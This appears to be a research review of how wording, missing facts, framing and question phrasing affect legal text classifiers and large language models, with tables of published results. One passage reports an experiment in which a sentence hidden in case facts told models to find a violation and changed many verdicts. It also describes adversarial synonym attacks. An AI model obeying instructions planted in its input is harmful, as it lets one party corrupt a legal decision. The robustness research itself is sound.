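To illustrate the argument, Lou and Shin altered 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams and gave them to three small OpenAI models. Accuracy generally fell when they added typos or sentences about beautiful scenery, and the models' ranking changed. They don't draw firm conclusions from this, and the changes are not very realistic. They put a typo in every second, third or fourth word, whereas the greenhouse message has only a few.

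The distinction between reasoning and lawyering is sound, but the claim that all existing benchmarks use expert-prepared text is too broad. *LegalBench* (2023), one of the criticised benchmarks, includes a task in which a model sorts people's own accounts of their problems into legal categories.

Classifiers can also score well on lay text when the labels are broad. In *That's So FETCH*, Steenhuis (2025) classified 419 real enquiries to a lawyer referral service with a combination of inexpensive models, and the correct category was among the top two predictions 97% of the time. A classifier can send the tenant in the invented example to a housing lawyer without information on whether the landlord registered the deposit, but it needs that information to pick the provision the landlord broke. How much testing on expert-prepared text overstates performance therefore depends on how specific the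 labels are.

### Questions with missing facts

*InsufficiencyBench* (Vincent, Calloway and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice that a legal question lacks a fact that could change the answer. It has 202 items: 58 base questions and 144 versions with something important missing. Practising attorneys annotated the items, which cover six areas of law and 24 US jurisdictions. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a language model, includes a similar test. One of its questions is about a goat that injured two farmhands, and it omits who owns the goat and which state's law applies.

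Both tests use F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R),

where P is precision and R is recall. A model that finds 80% of the missing facts with a precision of 40% scores 0.67, and one with these figures reversed scores 0.44. None of the ten frontier models that Vincent and colleagues tested scored above 0.46, and the median recall was 0.44, so a typical model overlooked more than half of the missing facts. Some models hedged on everything, including the complete questions, and others silently made up the missing fact and answered.

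This shows that models often fail to notice a gap, but not how much the gap harms their predictions. Zhang and colleagues measured that harm in LexPilot's main experiment. For each of 432 Chinese civil cases, they generated two conversations between a client and a lawyer, one complete and one missing the decisive facts, and legal experts corrected both. Ten models then predicted whether the court had supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim. Each model's score is the weighted kappa between its predictions and the courts' decisions.

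| Model | Facts missing | Facts missing, model may ask questions | Complete facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 |
| LegalOne-8B (legal model) | 0.337 | 0.366 | 0.492 |

The ten models averaged 0.35 with facts missing and 0.51 with complete facts. Both conversations were in the same lay style, so register can't explain the difference. But the researchers removed exactly the facts the court had relied on, and a real client will often mention some of them.

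A classifier with a fixed list of labels also usually has no way to answer "cannot tell". Returning no label means that no provision applies, which is a different answer. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) reports that standard systems averaged 15% accuracy on benefit claims with insufficient information, typically because they decided the claim anyway. A prompt that made the model go through a checklist of requirements reached 89% accuracy overall. Another remedy is to ask the user follow-up questions. In *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions*, a follow-up to the referral study, Steenhuis and Harvey (2026) found that inexpensive models classify problems well but have more trouble writing good follow-up questions in plain language.

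### Why controlled rewordings are still needed

Real lay questions are the better guide to how often a classifier will fail the people who use it, but a low score on them doesn't identify the cause. Different causes need different remedies, since training on varied wording could help with register but can't supply a fact that the user never mentioned. Rewording court text is still useful because controlled rewordings isolate the effect of wording. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* applies this method to lay language by comparing expert prompts with calm and distressed versions of the same scenarios.

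The two methods work best together. Researchers could start with real lay questions and interview the people who asked them to fill in the missing facts. They would then write each question in two registers, with and without the added facts. The results might look like these invented F1 scores:

| | Facts the user gave | Facts completed by interview |
|---|---|---|
| User's wording | 35 | 50 |
| Formal wording | 41 | 58 |

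Here formal wording adds 6 to 8 points and complete facts add 15 to 17. Lawyers would have to label the partial and complete versions separately, since a new fact can change which provisions apply. They would also have to check that the formal version doesn't correct the user's mistakes. If the rewriter changed the tenant's "theft" to "unlawful retention of the deposit", they would have done part of the classification themselves.

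Mistaken beliefs need a separate test, such as comparing the tenant's message with and without the sentence about theft. To separate the effects of topic mix and label differences, researchers could have the same lawyers label court facts and lay questions under the same instructions, then train on samples with the same mix of disputes. Testing every model on both kinds of text would show whether models trained on court facts fail only on lay questions. ILSIC already has 1,652 court cases set aside for validation, so this test would need no new data.

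## Why classifiers depend on wording and how training can reduce it

Developers can do more in training about wording than about the other reasons a classifier might fail on lay text. To choose a remedy, they need to know why fine-tuning makes a classifier depend on particular words.

### A one-word classifier

Fine-tuning reduces a number called the loss. The usual loss for a text x with correct label y is −ln p_y(x), where p_y(x) is the probability the model gives to y. The loss is 0 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 1, and 0.69 when it gives each of two labels 0.5.

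Suppose a training set has 1,000 sentences that overrule a precedent and 1,000 that don't. "Overruled" occurs in 940 of the overruling sentences and 10 of the others. A model that checks only for this word can learn to give a 0.99 probability of overruling (940/950) to sentences that contain it and 0.06 (60/1,050) to the rest. Its average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.14, and it labels 96.5% of the sentences correctly.

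Using one word as a cue removes about four fifths of the loss without requiring the model to learn anything about precedent. Most of the remaining loss comes from the 60 overruling sentences that don't contain the word. A model with 110 million parameters can memorise those sentences or find other keywords that identify them.

Suppose a paraphraser removes the word from 240 of the 940 sentences without changing their legal effect. The one-word model's recall then falls from 94% to 70%, while its precision stays at 99%. Legal-BERT's scores on the reworded overruling sentences followed almost the same pattern.

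### Decisive words and accompanying words

Relying on "overruled" is partly justified. When a court writes "we overrule *Smith*", the verb carries out the legal act, and the label would be wrong without that verb or an equivalent. Other features are only correlated with the label. For example, overruling sentences often contain citations because they name the cases they overrule, but adding a citation to another sentence doesn't change its correct label.

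To tell these apart, a researcher can change one feature, leave the rest of the text alone and ask a lawyer whether the correct label has changed. Even "overruled" is an imperfect cue, because US trial judges also overrule objections, which has no effect on precedent.

In *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM*, Belew (2025) describes an error by a BERT model further pretrained on US court decisions. In the misclassified sentence, a court rejects a constitutional challenge on the same basis as it had rejected such challenges in an earlier case. The court is following its earlier decision, but the model labelled the sentence as overruling with probability 0.99. The likely cause is the opening "we reject", which judges also use when rejecting precedents.

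All four models in Belew's study had an F1 above 0.95 on the overruling task, so such errors were rare. But near misses like this one are also rare in the data.

### A causal account of shortcuts

*Knowledge is Power* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains shortcuts with a five-step causal model of how a legal dataset comes about.

1. Each case has legally relevant content, C, such as the fact that Bob robbed Alice of her car.
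2. C alone determines the judgment, Y.
3. Whoever describes the case produces a text, T. It depends on C but also on incidental features, N, such as grammar, punctuation, the writer's habits and irrelevant details like Bob's age.
4. N and C are correlated in the data. For example, if men's robberies in a dataset happen to cause more damage, gender will predict the penalty.
5. The training program has only T and Y. It fits whatever in T predicts Y, which may be C, N or a mixture.

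The researchers list 25 patterns a model could learn and argue that 11 of them could reduce the training loss to zero. Only one of the 11 relies on C alone, and whether a model learns it depends partly on chance. Testing on an ordinary test set can't show whether the model has learned that pattern, because N also predicts the label there.

A sound paraphrase changes N but not C. A model that relied only on C would therefore give the original and the paraphrase the same label, satisfying the invariance requirement.

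The distinction is harder to apply to actual words. The researchers mostly treat function words as incidental, but function words such as "not", "unless" and "may" can change who owes what to whom. A remedy that suppresses function words in general could make a classifier less sensitive to differences in legal meaning.

### Punctuation and function words

To find out which words Legal-BERT relied on, the researchers masked each word of a human rights case in turn and measured how much the score for the correct label fell:

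F(dᵢ) = o(D) − o(D′).

Here o is the model's score for the correct label, D is the full text, and D′ is the text with word dᵢ masked. Chen, Zhang and colleagues then collected the top 5% of words in each case. The most common were the full stop, "the", "of", the comma, "to" and "and". The 2024 published version of *Rethinking the Development of Large Language Models from the Causal Perspective* also reports that Legal-BERT still had an F1 of 66.7 when given only these words, compared with 72.4 on the full text.

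This evidence is weaker than it looks. Full stops and "the" are among the most common tokens in any English text, so they would top the list even if the researchers had picked words at random. A better measure would divide the number of times each word makes the top 5% by the number of times it occurs. Random selection would also produce influential words with much the same frequency distribution as the training text, a match the researchers take as a sign that the model absorbed the data's imbalance. The F1 of 66.7 is also inflated, because they used the correct label to choose which words to keep.

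Their individual examples are more convincing. In one, masking a single legally irrelevant square bracket in "[the first applicant]" changed the prediction from no violation to violations of several articles, including those on liberty and freedom of expression.

To measure how common this is, the researchers designed eight small changes with advice from legal experts. Six mask one item: a function word, any word, a punctuation mark, an auxiliary verb, an article or a preposition. The other two remove the number in front of a fact or the dot after that number. The experts thought some of these changes would never alter the judgment and the others usually wouldn't.

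When predicting which human rights articles a state had violated, Legal-BERT changed between 0.17% and 0.34% of its predictions under each kind of change, and the eight rates add up to only 1.8%. These rates come from a table in Chen and colleagues' 2022 paper, and they contradict two claims in its text: that such changes made Legal-BERT alter at least 14.4% of its judgments, and that both of the paper's remedies beat it by at least 14% on this task. The 2024 version drops the 14.4% and gives a maximum of 11.27%, the rate for masking any one word in a contract provision.

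Even the 11.27% includes some reasonable label changes. The researchers point out that "vegetables" or "fruits" may be the word that shows a provision is about agriculture, and a person couldn't classify the provision either with that word masked.

Legal-BERT is therefore quite stable when one word is masked in a long list of facts, but this doesn't show that it would withstand a full rewording, which changes hundreds of words at once. Masking is also a poor imitation of a paraphrase because it leaves a gap that no human writer would produce.

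### Removing incidental text and restricting attention

Chen and colleagues propose two remedies that both use open information extraction, software that picks out statements of who did what, such as "she – was entitled to – special allowances". A second program identifies "she" as "the first applicant" and merges the two. This produces a network of phrases without most of the original grammar and punctuation.

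One remedy, called CIESAM, removes the text that the extraction software discards, so that the classifier can't learn from it. The other, CASAM, keeps the text but changes the model's attention, the mechanism by which each word's vector draws on the vectors of other words. BERT computes a score Sᵢⱼ for how much word i should draw on word j, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights. CASAM replaces the score with

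S′ᵢⱼ = αSᵢⱼ + (1 − α)SᵢⱼAᵢⱼ,

where Aᵢⱼ is 1 if the software linked the two words and 0 if it didn't, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. Linked pairs keep their score, and unlinked pairs have theirs multiplied by α.

Suppose α is 0.2 and a word's scores for a linked word and an unlinked word are both 2. The formula lowers the unlinked word's score to 0.4, so the weights change from 50% each to 83% and 17%, as intended. But if the unlinked word's score was −2, the formula raises it to −0.4, and its weight increases from 2% to 8%. The formula therefore moves the scores of unlinked words toward zero but doesn't block those words. The researchers also recommend a higher α when the extraction software is more accurate, which seems backwards, since the software's output has no effect when α is 1.

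These are the percentages of predictions that changed under five of the eight attacks in the 2022 paper:

| Masked item | Violations, Legal-BERT | Violations, CIESAM | Violations, CASAM | Contracts, Legal-BERT | Contracts, CIESAM | Contracts, CASAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function word | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 5.19 | 3.46 | 3.83 |
| Any word | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 11.27 | 9.09 | 10.35 |
| Punctuation mark | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 3.24 | 4.32 | 1.92 |
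| Article | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 1.56 | 4.08 | 0.83 |
| Preposition | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 5.12 | 3.53 | 3.74 |

CIESAM was slightly less stable than plain Legal-BERT under all eight attacks on predicted violations, and its results on contracts are mixed. The 2024 version leaves CIESAM out. CASAM does better in every row, but the differences on human rights cases are at most about a tenth of a percentage point.

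CASAM also seemed to improve accuracy. The 2024 version reports gains over Legal-BERT of 3.8 points in micro-F1 and 4.5 in macro-F1 on predicted violations, compared with the scores published with LexGLUE. Legal-BERT scored higher when Chen and colleagues trained it themselves, which reduced CASAM's lead to 1.5 points in micro-F1 and 2.5 in macro-F1.

Liang, Ma and Zhu (2026) later retested CASAM on other data in *LLM-Assisted Causal Structure Disambiguation and Factor Extraction for Legal Judgment Prediction*, with less favourable results. CASAM scored 92.75 on overruling sentences, below plain BERT's 95.69, and 87.21 on contract provisions, about the same as BERT's 87.01. Overruling sentences are short, so the extraction software may discard or unlink words that matter.

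Both remedies are limited mainly because the extraction software doesn't use legal knowledge. It can keep a legally irrelevant statement because the statement has a subject and an object, and it may drop a condition or a negation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the software can't separate C from N precisely.

Liang and colleagues try to add this knowledge by using a language model to pick out terms that relate to the elements of an offence. They then estimate how strongly each term influences the charge and add a penalty, Σᵢ(aᵢ − gᵢ)², that pushes the attention aᵢ on each word towards its estimated strength gᵢ. Their model scored 97.05 on overruling. But the filter keeps only nouns, verbs and proper nouns and excludes dates, so the penalty would not help the model attend to "not", "unless" or a deadline. The study's robustness checks change the causal graph or the data behind it, not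 the wording of the cases, so the model's stability under paraphrase is unknown.

Legal experts can also choose which incidental features a model should ignore. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) used expert knowledge to identify information that predicted the outcome but was legally irrelevant, then trained the model not to rely on it. This training made the passages behind the model's predictions match experts' annotations more closely. The closer match suggests that the predictions had a better legal basis, which should help with rewording, but comparing passages with annotations doesn't test that.

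### Phrases that give away the outcome

The causal model leaves out the judgment's possible influence on the wording, which matters for court text because judges usually write up the facts after deciding the case. Incidental features of the wording may therefore predict the label extremely well.

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied dependence on wording in 33,158 UK employment tribunal claims. Their models predicted from a short summary of the facts whether a claim won, lost or had some other result. One of the best models counted three-word phrases from a list of 5,000. A language model flagged 200 of these phrases, such as "claimant failed to", as likely to reveal the outcome. The researchers then retrained and retested the phrase-counting model with and without them.

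| Phrases in training | Phrases in testing | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| all | all | 62.3 |
| flagged only | flagged only | 56.1 |
| all | all except flagged | 60.9 |
| all except flagged | all except flagged | 61.6 |

A classifier using only the flagged phrases outscored two legal experts, who worked from the same summaries and scored about 51. Yet removing the phrases and retraining the model lowered its score by less than a point, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 1,128 test claims. Other words evidently carried much of the same information.

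The list of phrases is unreliable, though. A law professor judged 30 of them and agreed with the language model on only 53%. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the name of a common claim about wages. It may predict success because such claims often succeed. Some of the 56.1 could therefore reflect legitimate information about the type of claim.

Removing cues may reduce accuracy more in other tasks. A tribunal summary has about 80 words, so a model that loses one phrase can use others, but an overruling sentence may contain only one relevant verb.

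### Training on altered text

Developers can also keep the cues and add training texts with different wording. In *Adversarially Robust Neural Legal Judgement Systems*, Raj and Devi (2023) tried this in two ways after their synonym attack cut accuracy by roughly half. The abstract mentions four datasets, but the results cover only three.

One method was back-translation through French. The other was adversarial training, which uses the attack itself to produce new training texts. The model makes three passes through the original data and then seven through a mixture of originals and attacked copies, with new copies for each pass. The loss is

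L = −ln p_y(x) − γ ln p_y(x′),

where x′ is the attacked copy of x, and γ sets how much the copies count. The copy always keeps the original's label, y.

| Model and task | Ordinary training, original text | Ordinary training, attacked text | Back-translation, attacked text | Adversarial training, original text | Adversarial training, attacked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal-BERT, human rights | 83.4 | 36.3 | 39.4 | 82.0 | 64.1 |
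| Legal-BERT, US topics | 76.5 | 41.7 | 43.2 | 77.0 | 52.7 |
| Legal-BERT, Indian appeals | 63.4 | 25.3 | 41.7 | 61.0 | 52.0 |
| Hierarchical RoBERTa, human rights | 81.0 | 39.2 | 46.1 | 83.7 | 69.3 |
| Hierarchical RoBERTa, US topics | 78.0 | 43.2 | 45.0 | 78.1 | 61.5 |
| Hierarchical RoBERTa, Indian appeals | 74.9 | 37.2 | 42.0 | 71.5 | 58.3 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 11 to 30 points in these six comparisons. Accuracy on the original text hardly changed or rose slightly, except on the Indian appeals, where it fell by 2 to 3 points.

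Raj and Devi don't say whether they attacked the retrained models afresh or reused texts that had fooled the old ones. A retrained model could do well on reused texts and still fail on others designed to fool it. The labels are a larger problem. The only safeguard against changes in meaning was the same loose similarity check, so some of the gain may come from models learning to keep the old label when the facts have changed.

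### From synonyms to plain language

Training on synonyms probably helps only a little with plain-language rewording, because it doesn't vary the sentence structure. It might teach a classifier that "quash" and "annul" are similar, but replacing words with synonyms will never produce a sentence like "nobody can rely on that case any more".

Raj and Devi's results are indirect evidence that robustness to one kind of rewording doesn't carry over well to another. Back-translation changes grammar as well as words, but it improved accuracy on synonym attacks by less than 7 points in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. The comparison is somewhat unfair to back-translation, because the attack searches for each model's weak points. Nobody seems to have trained a legal classifier on synonyms and tested it on checked plain-language rewordings.

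### Paraphrase augmentation

A more direct approach is to train on plain-language rewordings themselves. With k paraphrases of each text, the loss becomes

L = −ln p_y(x) − (λ/k) Σⱼ ln p_y(x′ⱼ),

where λ sets the weight of the paraphrases. This is Raj and Devi's formula with an average over several paraphrases in place of one attacked copy. If "overruled" is missing from many of the paraphrases, the one-word model no longer achieves a low loss, and training has to find something else that the overruling sentences share.

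Training on paraphrases fails if their labels are wrong. Suppose a paraphraser rewrites 30 overrulings using "we disagree with", so that they no longer overrule anything but are still labeled as overrulings. If the training set has only 10 ordinary sentences with that phrase, a model that relies on it will learn to give those sentences a 0.75 probability of being overrulings, and will flag any sentence where a court uses the phrase about another court. A test set from the same paraphraser would have the same labeling errors, so measured accuracy on reworded text would rise while the classifier got worse.

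Recent prompts for legal augmentation try to prevent such changes. *PL-CA* (2025), a method for giving language models legal knowledge, used GPT-4o-mini to reword case facts while preserving charges, sentences, amounts and locations. The prompt also asked for "alternative legal terminology", so the new text stayed formal and would do little to prepare a model for ordinary English. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (2026), a general benchmark of augmentation methods, instead uses a paraphrasing prompt that asks for the same meaning and emotional tone. A legal version would need to specify which parties, duties, conditions and exceptions to preserve.

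Adding training data doesn't always improve accuracy. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), a study of models that evaluate legal answers, added artificial examples of labels that were scarce in the training data. The models returned those labels more often, but accuracy fell from 0.821 to 0.798. The researchers recommend augmentation only as a last resort, since experts could spend the time it takes to review artificial examples annotating real ones. They were trying to correct an imbalance between labels, so the result is only weak evidence about paraphrases, but lawyers who check rewordings face the same trade-off.

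### Consistency training

Consistency training penalises a model for giving different probabilities to a text and its paraphrase. A common form of the loss is

L = −ln p_y(x) + λ Σ_c p_c(x) ln[p_c(x) / p_c(x′)],

where the sum runs over all labels c. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. If a classifier gives "overrules" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.6 for the paraphrase, the divergence is

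0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23.

Calculating the divergence doesn't require the correct label, so developers can also use it on unlabelled text. For example, they could reword thousands of real messages to an advice service without paying lawyers to classify them. They would still need to know that each message and its reworded version should have the same label.

The penalty is also zero for a classifier that gives every text the same answer, so a large λ can make the model stable but useless. If the model is wrong about the original and right about the paraphrase, the penalty pulls the two predictions together and may make both wrong. If the paraphrase has changed "must" to "may", the penalty trains the classifier to ignore the difference. There seem to be no published tests of this loss on legal classifiers and reworded text as of late 2026.

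### Indifference to decisive words

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, measured this kind of insensitivity on general text. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to decide whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them with synonym and antonym attacks. A synonym attack succeeds if the model wrongly changes its answer, and an antonym attack succeeds if the model wrongly keeps it. In one example, "employers" was changed to "employee", and BERT still predicted with 99.5% confidence that one sentence followed from the other.

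| Training method | BERT, synonym attack | BERT, antonym attack | RoBERTa, synonym attack | RoBERTa, antonym attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6 | 57.5 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| Adversarial examples (A2T) | 21.7 | 56.5 | 19.8 | 56.8 |
| Random synonyms (SAFER) | 10.6 | 63.3 | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| Balanced, triplet version | 25.7 | 34.3 | 27.5 | 33.0 |

The figures are the percentages of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better. SAFER, which randomly replaces words with synonyms throughout training, gave the best protection against synonym attacks but made both models more likely to miss a real change in meaning. A2T, which is closer to Raj and Devi's method, had no clear effect on antonym attacks. Training a model to be stable under rewording can therefore make it less sensitive to changes in meaning, but does not always do so.

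The balanced method trains on both kinds of change. In its simpler, pairwise version, it adds this term to the ordinary loss:

α d(x, x⁺) + β max(0, m − d(x, x⁻)).

Here d is the distance between the model's vectors for two texts, x⁺ is a version of the original text with synonyms swapped in, and x⁻ is a version with an antonym swapped in. The first part pulls x⁺ towards the original, and the second pushes x⁻ at least m away from it. The weights α and β balance the two. The method protects less well against synonym attacks than SAFER, but antonym attacks succeed much less often than after ordinary training.

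A legal version could pair "we overrule *Smith*" with "*Smith* is no longer good law" as x⁺ and with "we decline to overrule *Smith*" as x⁻. Developers would have to choose the pairs separately for each task, because an automatic list of antonyms doesn't reflect which differences matter for the labels. For example, changing "must" to "may" should move a sentence away from the original if the labels are duties and permissions, but not if they are contract topics.

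### Rewriting inputs into a standard form

Developers can rewrite every input into one standard form before classification, instead of training the classifier to handle many wordings. If s is the rewriting program and f the classifier, the system returns f(s(x)) for an input x. When two wordings x and x′ produce the same standard text, s(x) = s(x′), a deterministic classifier must give them the same label. CIESAM, which reduces a text to extracted statements, is a partial example, as are the experiments in which ChatGPT rewrote uncertain passages in heavier legal language.

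The classifier should also be trained on text rewritten into the standard form, because otherwise that form may be another unfamiliar style. Rewriting doesn't necessarily remove shortcuts, such as wording that reveals the outcome. Watson and colleagues used fact summaries written by a language model with a prompt designed to leave out the outcome, but legal annotators still found language that revealed it in 289 of the 1,128 test claims.

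Rewriting a text can also settle the legal question before classification, and any error in the rewriting then becomes an error in the label. If the rewrite omits a condition or a negation, the classifier cannot recover it. Keeping the original alongside the rewrite lets a lawyer find such errors, and classifying both versions would identify the cases to check first, which are those where the labels differ.

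The rewriter may also be sensitive to wording and turn two paraphrases into texts with different facts or legal terms. Developers therefore need to measure flips across the whole system, starting from the user's original text, because testing the classifier only on standardised text would miss the errors that the rewriter introduces.

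## Whether large general-purpose models are less sensitive to wording

Much of a fine-tuned classifier's sensitivity to wording comes from the labelled examples it was trained on for a single task. A large general-purpose model can classify legal texts without such examples, by following a written instruction (a prompt). It was also trained on far more everyday English than a model like Legal-BERT. Both differences suggest that it should handle plain language better, but the wording of the prompt can also affect the label.

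### How a prompt produces a label

A classification prompt contains a question, the possible answers and the text. For the overruling task, it might ask "Does this sentence overrule an earlier decision, yes or no?" and then give the sentence. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program can add up the probabilities of the different spellings of each answer,

s(yes) = P("yes") + P("Yes") + P("YES"),

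and choose the answer with the higher total. Alternatively, the model writes out its reasoning and the program looks for a verdict at the end. It doesn't always find one, so some texts get no label. Many systems also choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts on different runs.

A fine-tuned classifier's label depends only on the text x, while a prompted model's label depends on the text and the question q. There are therefore two invariance requirements. If x′ has the same correct label as x, and q′ asks the same thing as q, then

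f(x′, q) = f(x, q) and f(x, q′) = f(x, q).

Whether the wording of the question or the wording of the text matters more depends on who writes the prompt. In an advice service's intake system, developers write the question once, and each client supplies a new text. A badly worded question could make the system less accurate, but two clients with the same problem would still get the same question. When judges or members of the public type their own questions, both the question and the text vary.

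### Expert, calm and distressed wording

*Beyond Expert Benchmarks* tests the effect of rewording the text. The researchers took prompts from LegalBench, a large collection of legal reasoning tasks, and rewrote each scenario in calm lay language, then rewrote the calm version in distressed language. They kept LegalBench's question templates and scoring, so only the scenario changed.

The three frontier models tested reacted very differently to changes in wording. The most robust was almost unaffected, while the least robust performed steadily worse as the wording moved away from the expert version. The effect also varied between areas of law, and distressed wording sometimes corrected an error by emphasising something helpful. These results support a suggestion in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that the best model for lawyers' prompts may not be the best one for people without lawyers.

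A steady decline in performance could come from the model's sensitivity to wording or from changes in content between versions. The distressed version would lack any fact that the calm version lost, and could lose more, so performance would fall in steps even if wording had no effect on the model. Emphasis can also add information that the expert version didn't contain. Lawyers could separate the effects of wording and content by labelling each version without seeing the others.

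*TEMPER* (2026), a study of mathematics problems, suggests that emotion affects accuracy more than register does. Emotional rewrites lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 2.6 points across eight models, except for the least natural-sounding rewrites, which lowered it by 5.2. Wordier paraphrases without emotion and rewrites in a Shakespearean style barely lowered accuracy, but the researchers tested these on only two small models. If law is similar, a model that handles calm plain English well could still do worse on messages from upset clients.

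Everyday language also leaves more for the reader to infer. A tenant might write "I was in hospital all that week" without saying that illness excuses the late rent. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), six models applied written rules to customer-support conversations, including 36 cases in which the customer mentioned an exception only indirectly. The share of verdicts that followed the literal reading ranged from 43% to 92%, with GPT-5.4 nano at about 90% and two Gemini models near 50%. Recent models evidently differ in how much weight they give indirect statements, so making a fact less explicit could change one model's label but not another's.

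### Persuasive framing and translation

*AFL-Law* tests changes that go beyond paraphrase. It compares models' verdicts on neutral versions of 100 Indian Supreme Court cases with their verdicts on versions that favour one side. The models were GPT-5.4 at two levels of reasoning effort, Llama 4 and two versions of Grok 4. Slanted framing changed GPT-5.4's neutral verdict in 71% of cases at the lower effort and 76% at the higher. For one Grok version, it changed every verdict. A legally irrelevant expert opinion in favour of one side changed 37% of the verdicts from the other Grok version and 33% of those from Llama 4.

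The framing rates are higher than most flip rates for paraphrases, but persuasive framing is meant to influence the verdict. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a legal decision-maker should be open to compelling arguments without being too impressionable. If the framing brought out a real argument in a close case, a changed verdict could be reasonable. But this can hardly justify changing the verdict in all 100 cases, as one model did, since some of them presumably had a clear answer.

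The researchers also conclude that more reasoning made GPT-5.4 more sensitive to framing, but the evidence for this is weak. If 25 cases were sensitive at only one of the two reasoning levels, 15 at the higher and 10 at the lower, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 42% of the time.

Verdicts were more stable when the researchers translated the cases into Hindi, Chinese and Spanish than when they slanted the text. These models therefore seem to respond more to the slant of a text than to its exact words, since translation replaces nearly every word and a slanted version can keep most of them. More reasoning made verdicts more stable across translation for Chinese and Spanish, but not for Hindi.

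The language of the instructions can matter too. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, models from different companies agreed less often when the rules were in Korean (an average kappa of 0.55) than in English (0.71). Asking for a written explanation before the verdict raised agreement to 0.64 in Korean and 0.78 in English. Most of the models gave mostly the same verdicts when asked the same question three times, so random variation explains only part of the disagreement.

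### Rewording a question about human rights

*Cited but Not Consulted* measures what happens when the facts stay the same and only the question changes. Its models read the facts of ECtHR cases and decided whether the state had violated a particular article, usually after writing out their reasoning. The researchers changed the question in three ways: they paraphrased it, asked about a different article, or replaced the article with a made-up authority. These are the percentages of verdicts that changed:

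| Model | Paraphrased question | Different article | Made-up authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 33.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.8 | 31.0 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 | 58.6 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 40.7 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16.7 | 36.7 | 10.0 |

All five are open models from 2024 and 2025 with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Paraphrasing changed fewer verdicts than asking about a different article did. It should, because the state may have violated one article and not the other.

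The paraphrase figures come from at most 30 cases per model, so each represents only four to seven changed verdicts. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 6% to 31% for the Qwen models and 12% to 41% for Llama 3.1. These intervals are too wide to rank the models. The researchers ran each prompt with a single random seed and didn't measure how much verdicts vary between seeds, so the paraphrase may not have caused some of the changes.

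Stable models weren't necessarily accurate. Llama 3 8B changed only 14.8% of its verdicts, but its accuracy was 48% on a sample with equal numbers of violations and non-violations, no better than guessing.

In the same experiment, the researchers hid a sentence in the facts telling the model to find a violation, and between 18.5% and 41.4% of the verdicts changed. A party who writes part of the input could exploit this weakness without changing any facts. Classifiers like Legal-BERT don't have it because they don't follow instructions.

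### Nine ways to ask about insurance cover

The broadest legal test of question wording grew out of a debate in the US courts. Judges often interpret a contract or statute by its ordinary meaning, the way an ordinary English speaker would understand it. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, the dispute was over whether a contractor's installation of an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked language models what the word means, and argued that they could help because their training data covers so much ordinary usage.

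Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested this argument on 138 scenarios based on real insurance policies. The models had to classify each loss as covered or not covered by the policy. They tested 14 open models, from GPT-2 to Llama models with 70 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023. The researchers mostly chose models with little training after pretraining, because Newsom's argument was about the amount of text a model learns from.

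Each model answered nine versions of every question. The third column of the table gives the label that would result if a model always answered "yes" or "A". The last column counts how often a model's label for each version differed from its majority label for that scenario.

| Question | Answer that means "covered" | Label if always "yes" or "A" | Minority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered, yes or no? | yes | covered | 188 |
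| Covered, no or yes? | yes | covered | 275 |
| Not covered? | no | not covered | 489 |
| Agree that he is covered? | yes | covered | 501 |
| Agree that he is not covered? | no | not covered | 1,045 |
| Disagree that he is covered? | no | not covered | 1,256 |
| Disagree that he is not covered? | yes | covered | 918 |
| A: covered, B: not covered | A | covered | 809 |
| A: not covered, B: covered | B | not covered | 493 |

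The models gave the same label to all nine questions in only nine of 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. Minority labels made up 5,974 answers, or 32% of the total. Nine coin flips per scenario would put an average of 36% in the minority, so the models as a group were barely more consistent than chance. GPT-4 was much more consistent, with 18% of its answers in the minority and the same label on at least seven of the nine questions for 125 of the 138 scenarios.

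These results only partly measure sensitivity to paraphrase, because four of the versions contain a negation, "disagree" or both. One asks whether the reader disagrees that someone is not covered, which is confusing for people too. If a model ignored the scenario and always answered "yes" or "A", its answers would split five to four every time. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama fits this pattern. It answered "covered" to the basic question in all 138 scenarios and split five to four in 129 of them. The negated questions are a useful control because that model would have looked perfectly stable in an ordinary paraphrase test. But a model that fails on them wouldn't necessarily fail on a simple rewording.

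When Purushothama and colleagues left out the four versions with the most minority labels, all the remaining labels agreed in 33% of cases, compared with about 6% expected from coin flips. The models were therefore somewhat consistent on easier questions, but not nearly consistent enough to decide insurance claims.

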